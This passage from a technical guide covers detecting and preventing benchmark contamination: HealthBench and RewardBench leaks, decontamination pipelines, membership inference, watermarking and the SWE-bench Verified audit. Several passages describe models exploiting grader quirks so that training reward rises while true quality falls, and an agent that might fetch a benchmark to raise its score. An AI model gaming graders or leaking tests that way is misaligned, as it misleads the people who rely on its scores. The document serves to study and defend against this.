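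Zhang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on user-facing conversations from HealthBench Consensus, a subset limited to criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as referring an emergency. They evaluated the models on the same subset, and scores rose by 40% to 67% relative to their starting values. If the training and test conversations overlapped, part of that gain came from training on the test questions. But the reward was based on the researchers' own list of over 100 criteria, so the models were trained on HealthBench's prompts, not directly on its rubrics.

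All three papers disclose what they trained on, so this is not dishonest. But HealthBench is no longer held out from any of these models, and a developer who builds on one of them, or trains on its outputs, may unknowingly inherit that exposure.

### What a random split still measures

Splitting one set at random keeps the test conversations out of training and can expose memorization. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, used 3,000 HealthBench questions for training and held out 2,000. They gave GPT-5.1 the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer for each training question, had it write three reference answers, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 9,000 examples. The Qwen model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the held-out questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

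If a team had tested this model on all 5,000 questions and the held-out score had stayed at about 41%, the combined score would have been 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 41 = 47.6%. The team would have reported a gain of more than six points, even though the model had not improved on new questions.

A rise in the held-out score shows that the model has improved on new conversations from the same source, graded by rubrics in the same style, but not necessarily that it has improved at medicine more broadly. A model can learn what HealthBench's physicians tended to ask for, such as a follow-up question about the patient's location or a warning about when to seek care. These habits earn points on both the training and held-out sets of a random split, which can give the model an advantage over models that never trained on HealthBench.

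This is one reason not to compare Lan and colleagues' best score, 0.788 for a 14-billion-parameter model, with scores from models that never saw the set. Another is that they mainly used Qwen3-32B both to reward the model in training and to score it afterward, so any quirk of that grader that the model learned to exploit would also raise its test score. A third is that their scoring formula gives every criterion a positive weight, whereas HealthBench's rubrics include negative points for dangerous content. Their paper's most important comparison, 0.788 for the new training method against 0.762 for the usual one, is much safer because both models had the same training conversations and the same grader.

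Fan and Yoon show that the worry about the grader is realistic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then repeated the run with GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger graders fell. They also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and deleted the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. A perfectly clean split between training and test items wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the grader.

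Teams can also get physician-written rubrics without training on the test set. After their failed pilot, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions from other sources, and 111 physicians revised them. Training a similar small model on the result raised its score on HealthBench Hard from 5.2% to 22.9%. The physicians' work cost $15,173, or about $2 per question. That pays for only about five minutes of physician time per question, which is not much for three preference votes and a two-person review of each rubric. The quality may be good enough for training data, where a few bad rubrics do limited harm, but a team should expect to pay far more per item for a test set it intends to trust.

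### How Skywork's training data came to overlap RewardBench

The best-documented accidental leak involves graders. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which are graders that give each answer a numerical score. They selected about 80,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets as training data. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Their larger grader took first place on RewardBench, which tests graders on its own pairs and counts an item as correct if the better answer gets the higher score.

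About 28,000 of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that a language model wrote. The Magpie method gives a chat model the empty template that normally surrounds a user's message, and the model fills in a message that a user might send. Llama 3.1 405B produced Magpie Ultra's prompts this way and answered them, and another grader ranked the answers. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, wrote that he would never have expected the dataset to contain a benchmark.

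Lambert's *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* describes the search that found the overlap. His script split the prompts of both datasets into sequences of 7 to 13 words and flagged every training prompt that shared a sequence with a RewardBench prompt. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of which were math or programming problems. Liu and colleagues counted 5,402 matching training prompts, nearly all from Magpie Ultra.

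Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that Llama reproduced them when asked to invent user messages, but nobody has confirmed this. Some of the overlap also arose because one of RewardBench's sources had taken prompts from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so the benchmark was already contaminated when it was released.

For version 0.2 of the dataset, Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000 pairs. The number of matching training prompts fell by 92%, from 5,402 to 445. But the remaining matches were scattered across the other sources, so the number of RewardBench prompts with at least one match fell by only about a third, from 673 to 460. The 92% figure alone therefore makes the problem look closer to solved than it was.

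| Training dataset | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Surprisingly, the graders scored slightly higher on RewardBench when Liu and colleagues retrained them on the cleaned data, version 0.2. The smaller grader rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

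Other explanations are plausible. The leaked prompts came with new answers and new labels, so the training data did not reveal which RewardBench answers were right. The script's matching rule was also loose, so some matches may have been stock phrases found in many programming exercises. The half-point difference could also be ordinary variation between training runs. On this evidence, the overlap probably did little to inflate Skywork's rank, and the other two datasets in the table had also exposed many competing graders to RewardBench prompts.

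Liu and colleagues then filtered their data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench. They did not release the new graders, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score came from better grading or overfitting. A bigger concern is that if RewardBench scores guided their choice of training data, a search for matching text would not reveal it.

Lambert could run his search only because Skywork had published its data. Outsiders found the paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because that data was public too. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that Skywork trained its second generation of graders on up to 40 million pairs that it did not release, so outsiders can't run the same search on them. He argues that this rewards secrecy, since only developers who publish their data get caught. RewardBench's leaderboard adds to the incentive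 to hide data by flagging graders known to have trained on the overlapping data. Wang would instead label every grader by how much its developers have disclosed, which seems fairer.

### Paraphrases, translations and other indirect copies

A reworded copy of an item can still leak it, which researchers sometimes call soft contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) reports the size of this effect in models deliberately trained on leaked questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With fairly heavy contamination, three such models scored 31 to 54 points above a clean reference on exact copies of the leaked questions, and 27 to 54 points above it on reworded versions with the same meaning. On new questions from the same benchmark, the advantage was only 6 to 9 points.

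So rewording a question removed very little of the advantage. The models were trained on the original questions and tested on reworded versions. In practice it is usually the other way around, but there is no obvious reason why the direction should matter much. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models gained 36 to 62 points even on new questions, possibly because the correct answers have a recognizable style that a model can learn from a sample of them.

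Developers create such copies all the time, often on purpose, because paraphrasing and translating are cheap ways to get more from good data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes what the company found when it searched the data for two of its language models. The search covered post-training data, which teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools after its general training on text. Among the matches were:

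- problems from MATH-500 in Chinese, some of which asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer;
- a well-known travel puzzle in several languages, with a distance of 50 meters instead of 500;
- tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work in a computer's command line, with new file paths and setup instructions in front;
- problems whose solution contained the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, as an intermediate step.

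Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can spread a leak to another model. If the first model has memorized test items, it may reproduce them in the data it generates, as Llama apparently did for Magpie Ultra. A filter can search that text for the items. But developers can also train the second model to match the first one's probabilities for each next word, as NVIDIA did over a trillion tokens of text. Those probabilities may reflect what the first model learned from a contaminated source even when the text is clean, and a text filter can't detect that.

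The same thing can happen to a grader. Suppose the team puts all 200 labeled items in the prompt of a large grader, has it grade 50,000 new answers, and trains a small grader on those verdicts. The small grader's training data contains none of the physicians' labels, but the labels influenced the verdicts it was trained on, so the 200 items are not held out from it.

Held-out items can also leak through AI agents that assemble training data. If a developer asks an agent to raise a model's score on a medical benchmark, the quickest solution may be to download the benchmark or a dataset derived from it. The developer should keep the held-out set where the agent can't read it, and run everything the agent collects through a filter that the agent doesn't control.

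Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without copying any of its items. NVIDIA built a training environment for the skills that a public finance benchmark measures, and compared the environment's coverage with the benchmark's list of task categories to find gaps. In such a case, every training question can be new, and a contamination filter should let them through. This is a reasonable way to teach financial analysis. But a later score on that benchmark would partly measure how well the developers had matched its categories, so they should disclose the preparation alongside the score.

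### A decontamination pipeline

A filter that looks for indirect copies needs several stages, because methods cheap enough to run on millions of training samples make too many mistakes, and more careful methods are too expensive to run on everything. The team could follow these steps, which largely match NVIDIA's:

1. **Normalize the text.** Put everything in lower case, standardize spaces and punctuation, and strip templates that recur throughout a dataset. Otherwise thousands of samples will match only because they begin with the same instructions.
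2. **Match word sequences.** Break each test item into overlapping sequences of, say, 8 and 13 words, known as n-grams, and measure what share of them appears in each training sample.
3. **Retrieve near neighbors.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Compare every test item with every training sample this way. NVIDIA first cuts the texts into short overlapping windows, so that a question buried in a long document still stands out.
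4. **Shortlist the closest samples.** For each test question, NVIDIA keeps the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top 2 on each measure, then drops pairs that are not very similar on either one.
5. **Have a language model judge each pair.** NVIDIA calls this model the judge. It compares a training sample with a test item, and has nothing to do with the grader that scores answers.
6. **Remove the contaminated samples.**
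7. **Log every decision.** Record the sample's identifier and source, the test item it matched, both similarity scores, the verdict and the action taken.

Developers can use the log to recheck old decisions when a better filter becomes available, and to identify which source contained the matches. The log should also record how many test items had a match, since the Skywork case shows that the number of removed samples can be misleading. If the test set is secret, the log is as sensitive as the items, because a removed paraphrase reveals the original question.

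### A paraphrase that word matching misses

Suppose one of the team's items is this question: "A 67-year-old man taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation starts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. What should his doctor check within the next week?" The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the answer is the INR, a blood test of clotting. The question has 23 words, so it contains 16 overlapping 8-word sequences.

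A training sample that changes only "man" to "woman" and "his" to "her" still shares 6 of the 16 sequences, or 38%. Lambert's script would flag it, because one shared sequence is enough. NVIDIA's word-matching rule would not, since it requires half of the sequences to match. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a third rule, which flags an item if matching sequences cover more than half of its text. Here they cover 13 of the 23 words, or 57%, so that rule would flag the sample. The result of a search for "8-gram overlap" can therefore depend heavily on which rule the developer used.

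The same question could be reworded as: "An older patient on a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat has just started co-trimoxazole for cystitis. Which blood test does the patient need in the coming days?" Co-trimoxazole is another name for the same antibiotic, and the answer is still the INR. The two questions share no two consecutive words, so every word-matching rule would miss the paraphrase. Wang notes that even smaller changes may defeat word matching on multiple-choice questions, such as shuffling the options or writing "a." instead of "A)".

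An embedding model would probably place the two warfarin questions close together. It might also retrieve a harmless question about warfarin and leafy vegetables, so the pipeline needs a judge.

### Answer leakage and method leakage

NVIDIA used Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge. The model receives both texts, writes a sentence of reasoning and picks one of six labels. The table illustrates the labels with invented examples based on the warfarin item.

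| Label | Relationship to the test item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The same question with minor edits at most | The version with a woman |
| Paraphrase | The same problem in different words | The version with a blood thinner and cystitis |
| Answer leakage | Solving the training problem also gives the test answer | "Write a complete monitoring plan for this patient" |
| Method leakage | The same method solves both, with different details | The same question about another antibiotic that strengthens warfarin |
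| Style overlap | Only the topic or format is the same | A question about warfarin and diet |
| No contamination | Unrelated | A question about a broken wrist |

The judge also rates severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed). NVIDIA deleted samples that received one of the first four labels with a severity of at least 3.

The separate severity rating is useful because the labels alone don't determine what to remove. Answer leakage is nearly always a problem, but method leakage is often legitimate training material. A medical model should learn that several antibiotics interact with warfarin, and a filter that deleted every question about this would make the model worse at medicine. However, if the training data contains 40 near-identical questions that differ only in the antibiotic, a correct answer to the test item shows very little. The cutoff should depend on what the developers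 want the score to measure, and they should report it with the score.

The judge, like a grader, also needs checking. The team could ask a physician to review 50 borderline pairs, especially ones labeled as method leakage, before relying on the judge for the rest.

### What the filter catches

NVIDIA compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0%. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500 had a match, while eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had none. Removing so few samples barely shrinks the training set, so developers have little reason to skip this step.

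Real training data isn't labeled for contamination, so NVIDIA tested the filter on copies it made itself. It took every question from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and altered each one in 13 ways, most of them at four strengths. It mixed the resulting 14,000 or so altered questions with nearly 13,000 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The table shows the share of altered questions that the combined methods caught.

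| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the middle part kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Rewritten as a more general problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Word matching alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and embedding similarity alone found about half. The judge found 87.5% of the altered questions for Terminal-Bench and 79.1% for GPQA, with one false alarm. Some of the misses hardly matter, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer reveal anything.

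In the earlier example of the team with 200 questions, 50 leaked questions raised a policy model's score by 10 points, or 0.2 points each. If the 50 leaks were paraphrases, word matching might miss all of them and leave the full 10-point error. A filter that caught 93.2% would miss three or four, leaving an error of about 0.7 points. If the leaks were translations, a filter that caught 79.4% would miss about ten, leaving an error of about 2.1 points.

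Those figures assume one copy of each question. If a synthetic data program had written five paraphrases of each, and the filter's misses were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.932⁵, or 30%. About 15 of the 50 questions would remain in the training data. If one paraphrase is enough for the model to learn the answer, the error would be 3 points. A filter that works well on single copies can therefore miss a noticeable share of the questions when each has been paraphrased many times. Developers should search collections of paraphrases, like the Soofi S dataset, especially carefully.

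The test probably understated the filter's false-alarm rate. The harmless questions came from other benchmarks, and few of them are likely to share a test question's method but differ in the details. Such questions are hard for a judge to classify, and NVIDIA's figures do not show how it handles them.

NVIDIA also acknowledges that the judge checks only pairs shortlisted by methods that use less compute, and that the filter examines only the question in each training sample. The second limit matters more for expert-labeled sets because the filter would not check the answer part of a sample, where a physician's reference answer, rubric or written comments could appear. The team should run separate searches for its prompts, reference answers, rubrics and comments.

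### Filtering for a secret set

All of these searches need a copy of the test items. That isn't a problem for a public benchmark, so NVIDIA could build one store of benchmark questions, share it across all its runs, and use remote services for the embeddings and the judge. If the team did the same with its 200 secret items, it would be handing them to the people who prepare training data and perhaps to outside companies. But the team can't keep every copy to itself either, because then nobody else could search the training data for leaks.

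A canary string avoids the dilemma, but only for copies that still carry it. The team has several other options.

**Hashes.** A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. The team could give a developer the hashes of word sequences from its items, and the developer could hash its training data and look for matches. The obvious method, hashing every overlapping sequence of 8 words, is unsafe because anyone who knew 7 consecutive words of an item could find the next one by trying every word in a dictionary. By moving along one word at a time and repeating the search, a laptop could recover the whole question in seconds.

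Hashing a few sequences that don't overlap prevents this. For the warfarin question, the team could hash words 1 to 8 and words 9 to 16. The second sequence would still catch the version with a woman, since neither edit falls within it. But two texts that differ by a single word have unrelated hashes, so hashing can never find a paraphrase.

A few trusted people who don't work on the model or the grader could hold the items and run the full filtering pipeline, including the judge model, on their own computers. They should delete the contaminated samples themselves, because anyone who saw a list of samples to remove could read them and work out what the test contains. They could also delete a thousand random samples at the same time, which would hide the few dozen contaminated ones and barely shrink a dataset of millions.

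**Sending the training data to the custodian.** In the cybersecurity model's pipeline, the developers built a searchable index of the training data and looked up each test item in it. With this method, a developer can send its training data to the custodian, who holds the locked labels, instead of receiving the test items. This would be impractical for the trillions of words in a model's general training data, and few companies would agree to it. But a grader's fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, and the custodian can check all of them. With NVIDIA's limit of 24 candidates per question, 200 items would need at most 4,800 judgments, which is a small job for a language model. A physician could then review the pairs it flagged.

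The third option is best for data that the team controls, and it should be routine before anyone trains a new version of the grader. A large company that keeps private benchmarks would do better with a filtering team. NVIDIA included an internal chat benchmark among the 30 it searched for, so a developer that owns both a private set and the training data can protect the set.

The team has much less control over models from other companies. It can offer those companies hashes and ask in writing which filters they ran, but it can't check their answers. The most reliable protection is still to test those models on items newer than they are.

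## Testing whether a model or grader has seen the set

Access rules and filters sometimes fail, and outsiders can't check the training data of most commercial models. The team with 200 physician-labeled items may therefore need to test a finished model or grader for signs that it trained on them. Some tests need the probabilities the model assigns to text, and others need only its answers. Planted markers work only if the team added them before the set leaked. Comparing scores on old and new items needs no special access, but it takes many labels.

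### Membership inference

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. Membership inference uses this to guess whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest score is the average log probability of the tokens, but it is also high for unseen text that is easy to predict. Min-K% Prob, a common alternative, averages over only the least likely tokens:

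Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ_{t in E} log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here E is the K% of tokens in text x that the model gave the lowest probabilities. In the warfarin question from the previous section, these might include the patient's age and the name of the antibiotic. A model trained on the question should give even these tokens fairly high probabilities.

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that Min-K% scored about 0.7 on a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training. When the seen and unseen articles came from the same period, it scored about 0.5. They then replaced the benchmark's older articles with unseen ones of similar age, and the AUC was again 0.7. The test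 had been detecting the age of the text, not whether the model had trained on it.

Methods that use more compute help only somewhat. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) trained thousands of small reference models, some with a given text and some without it. The attack's AUC still stayed below 0.7 for models trained in practical settings.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that gave entrants the full weights of two code-writing models, StarCoder2 3B and 7B, and files that the models had and had not trained on. To remove easy cases, the organizers trained a simple word-based classifier to separate the two groups and kept only the files it got wrong. They ranked the entries on new files and on another model, Mellum, that entrants had not been given.

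The winner, SERSEM, reached an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, while all the other methods, including Min-K%, scored between 0.56 and 0.61. SERSEM gives extra weight to comments, long names and other text that programmers choose freely, and it examines activations inside the network. The competition had only two submissions, so better methods may well be possible. SERSEM needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

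A test with a respectable AUC can still be poor at identifying individual texts with confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore recommend reporting how many training texts a test catches at a very low false-positive rate, the share of unseen texts it wrongly flags. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) gives both figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a clinical dataset, a case fairly close to that of a fine-tuned grader. The AUC was 0.74, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test caught only 12.4% of the training texts.

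Suppose the team's grader had trained on 50 of the 200 items and the same test worked equally well on it. The test would flag about six of the 50 and one or two of the other 150. The team couldn't tell which flags were correct, but the total of seven or eight would be evidence that the grader had trained on some of the items. A grader that had trained on none of them would get about two flags, and would get seven or more less than 1% of the time.

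That reasoning works only if the false-positive rate is 1% on the team's items. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that ordinary membership inference can't establish that rate, because nobody knows how the same model would have responded to the text if it hadn't been trained on it. The paper makes exceptions for random canary strings, watermarks, and getting the model to reproduce the data.

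### The exchangeability test

Testing the whole file at once can give a firmer guarantee. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. The test works like this:

1. Divide the published file into blocks of neighboring items.
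2. Compute the log probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each block many times and average the log probabilities.
4. Subtract the average for the shuffled versions from the figure for the published order.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average.

The t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had never seen the file. The p-value is valid only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. A file sorted by medical specialty would fail this condition, and a model that never saw the file may still find the questions easier to predict in sorted order. The team can avoid the problem by shuffling its items before publishing them.

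Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. They detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times but missed the three that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable when a set appeared about four times.

Oren and colleagues also tested four public language models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. Across about 30 tests, uncontaminated models would produce a value that low about 3% of the time, and the paper rightly treats the result as borderline.

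*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found p-values below 0.001 on four of them for three 7-billion-parameter chat models. In at least one of the four, XQuAD, each passage has several questions. If the file kept those questions together, a model that had never seen the set might also have assigned the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders, so the low p-value on XQuAD is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears.

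The test can detect a leak only if the model trained on many items together in their original order. Fine-tuning programs usually shuffle examples and treat each one separately, so a grader fine-tuned on all 200 items could still pass.

### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues take a different approach, which doesn't depend on order. They combine many weak membership scores over a whole dataset:

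1. The owner provides the suspect items and a private set from the same source that the model can't have seen.
2. The tester computes 52 membership scores for half of each set.
3. A linear model learns which scores best separate the two sets.
4. The tester applies the linear model to the other halves and uses a t-test to check whether the sets still differ.

In tests on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, the method used 1,000 texts from each set. It detected training on all 20 parts of the dataset at a p-value below 0.1 and raised no false alarms when comparing two unseen sets. More than half of the parts needed only about 100 texts.

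Dataset inference gave weaker results in a harder trial. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included four benchmarks, with each item appearing once. Dataset inference detected two of the four when the private set consisted of other questions from the same benchmark, and none when it consisted of rewordings.

The team's main difficulty is having only 200 items, because splitting them leaves 100 for fitting 52 weights and 100 for the test. Building the private set takes less work than it sounds, since physicians only have to write the questions. They need to label answers only if the team also wants to test for memorized labels.

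### Tests that need only a model's answers

Many commercial services return text without probabilities. For these, *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of a dataset and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. The outputs change more if the model had already trained on the data. A serious drawback for private sets is that the tester must upload the items to the company under suspicion. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses only outputs, but its method fails if the model trained on fewer than half of the items, so it would miss a leak of 50 items out of 200.

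A tester can also try to get the model to reproduce the items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports a test in which six models had to supply a word hidden from each of 513 MMLU questions. They were right 47.4% of the time on average, which the paper treats as strong evidence of memorization because a random guess would almost never succeed. But the word can often be inferred from context. For example, someone who had never seen a particular question about warfarin could still complete "atrial" with "fibrillation". The models also reproduced the exact wording of a hidden wrong answer 14.2% of the time, which is harder to explain without exposure. Running both tasks on newly written questions would provide a fairer baseline than random guessing.

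### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public example of this approach is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that expert engineers screened for quality. Each consists of a bug report from an open-source project and a person's fix for it. The model being evaluated is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

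OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's ID, description, official fix and tests. GPT-5 then had up to 15 turns to get three other models to reveal details of the problem. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem the reply contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

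| Model | What it was given | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The ID and part of the description | The official fix, including the exact condition it added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and the topic | The file, the function, a comment word for word, and the four lines of code the fix changed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The ID alone | Details of the description and the fix, including a text pattern and line numbers |

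This is strong evidence that each model had trained on at least some of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 each model could reproduce, so the audit gives no contamination rate. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code instead of from the benchmark, but that hardly matters for the scores, since the fix is the answer either way. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

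The audit also found flaws in the problems themselves. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. The 59.4% does not measure contamination. It also can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 did not solve consistently.

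Flawed problems can still help reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which software version had introduced that parameter.

The team could probe a model in the same way, using only medical items that it is willing to retire.

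### Markers planted before release

A team that plans ahead can place markers in the set and calculate exactly how often a clean model would match them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, named their method after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes:

1. Choose several trigger phrases and put each one in a few extra items.
2. For each trigger, pick one of the possible answers at random and list it as correct, whether or not it is.
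3. Mix these items into the published set.
4. Later, find the suspect model's most common answer for each trigger and count how many match the random choices.

A model that never saw the set can't know the random choices. With K possible answers, it matches each trigger with probability 1/K. With B triggers, the probability that a clean model matches at least τ of them is

P = Σ_{i=τ}^{B} C(B, i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

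where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers from B. The formula holds even for a clean model that always picks option A when unsure, because the randomness comes from the listed answers and not from the model.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on a test set with ten answer options and eight triggers. Every contaminated model matched at least seven triggers, which a clean model would do 0.000073% of the time. No clean model matched more than one. The contaminated models had trained directly on the test set, and the signal would probably be weaker if the items were a tiny part of a large training run.

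A grader that only accepts or rejects answers has K = 2, so chance matches are much more common. It would match all eight triggers by chance 0.4% of the time, and at least seven 3.5% of the time. With ten triggers, it would match all of them about 0.1% of the time. At three items per trigger, the team would need 30 extra items, but physicians wouldn't have to label them because the labels are random. The team would have to leave these items out of its agreement scores. About half of the labels would be wrong, so the items should be on harmless subjects in case someone trains a medical model on them.

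Watermarking puts the signal in the wording of the questions, which avoids the need for false labels. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase each question while favoring a "green" half of the vocabulary. A secret key and the preceding words determine which tokens are green at each point. To test a suspect model, the researchers fed it the questions and counted how many of its next-token predictions were green. A model that hasn't trained on the questions should predict green tokens about half the time, so a binomial test on the count gives the p-value.

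They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the watermarked questions. On a set of 325,000 tokens, a leak that raised accuracy by 5.1 points gave a p-value of about 0.000002. On a set of 64,000 tokens, a 3.1-point leak gave a p-value of 0.06, and a 9.9-point leak gave 0.00003. If the team's 200 items averaged 100 tokens each, they would total 20,000 tokens. Assuming an equally strong signal per token, a 10-point leak would then give a p-value of roughly 0.01, and the test would probably miss a 3-point leak.

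Rastogi and colleagues' method, STAMP, makes the test more sensitive on small sets by comparing versions of the same item. It rewords each item several times, using a different watermark key each time. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. A model that trained on the published versions should assign them higher probability than the private ones. STAMP detected all four benchmarks in the trial where dataset inference detected two, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007.

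The published and private versions of each item must come from the same process. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text written by language models than to human text, so comparing a physician's original question with a machine rewording could mislead. A small change in wording can also alter the right answer to a medical question, so physicians would have to recheck every published item.

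### Reworded and newly dated items

The remaining tests compare scores. If a model does well on the original items only because it memorized them, it should do worse on equivalent items that it hasn't seen.

Rewording existing questions is the cheapest way to produce such items. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on plain rewordings and to 54.5% on rewordings that described key subjects indirectly. But GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on its own rewordings, while Llama 3.3 70B did 13.6 points worse. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so these differences could be largely noise. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%, which would make the drop on indirect rewordings 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

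Even a precisely measured drop would be hard to interpret. Describing a drug indirectly can make a question harder, so a model that has never seen the original question may also score lower. A small drop does not suggest that a model is clean, because models deliberately trained on leaked questions kept nearly all of their advantage on rewordings, as the previous section described.

Another test compares a model's scores on items older and newer than the model. A sharp fall on the newer items may mean that the model has seen the older ones, provided that both groups are equally hard. But medical guidelines change, and a model may also do worse on newer items because it doesn't know the new guidance. In the Wikipedia experiment by Maini and colleagues, a difference in age alone produced a false signal.

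### Fresh twin sets and how many items they need

A new set made by the same procedure as the old one gives the cleanest comparison. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems that matched the GSM8K benchmark in style and difficulty. Sander and colleagues note that many models scored significantly lower on it than on the original. Researchers also call a new set built long after the original a retro-holdout. Whoever builds a new set has to show that it is as hard as the original, for example by testing models that were finished before either set existed.

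The comparison can detect every kind of leak, including repeated testing that never put an item into training. Its weakness is statistical. To detect a difference between two agreement rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the team's grader agrees with physicians on 80% of items it hasn't memorized, but has memorized 60 of the 200 labels, its expected agreement on the old set is (60 + 0.8 × 140) / 200 = 86%. Detecting this 6-point difference takes 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.16) / 0.0036, or about 610 items in each set. The table gives this and other cases, including the policy model from the first section that had trained on 50 questions with their answers.

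| Leak | Score on new items | Score on old items | Items needed in each set | Chance of detection with 200 in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader memorized 50 labels | 80% | 85% | 900 | 26% |
| Grader memorized 60 labels | 80% | 86% | 610 | 36% |
| Grader memorized 100 labels | 80% | 90% | 200 | 81% |
| Policy model trained on 50 answers | 60% | 70% | 350 | 56% |

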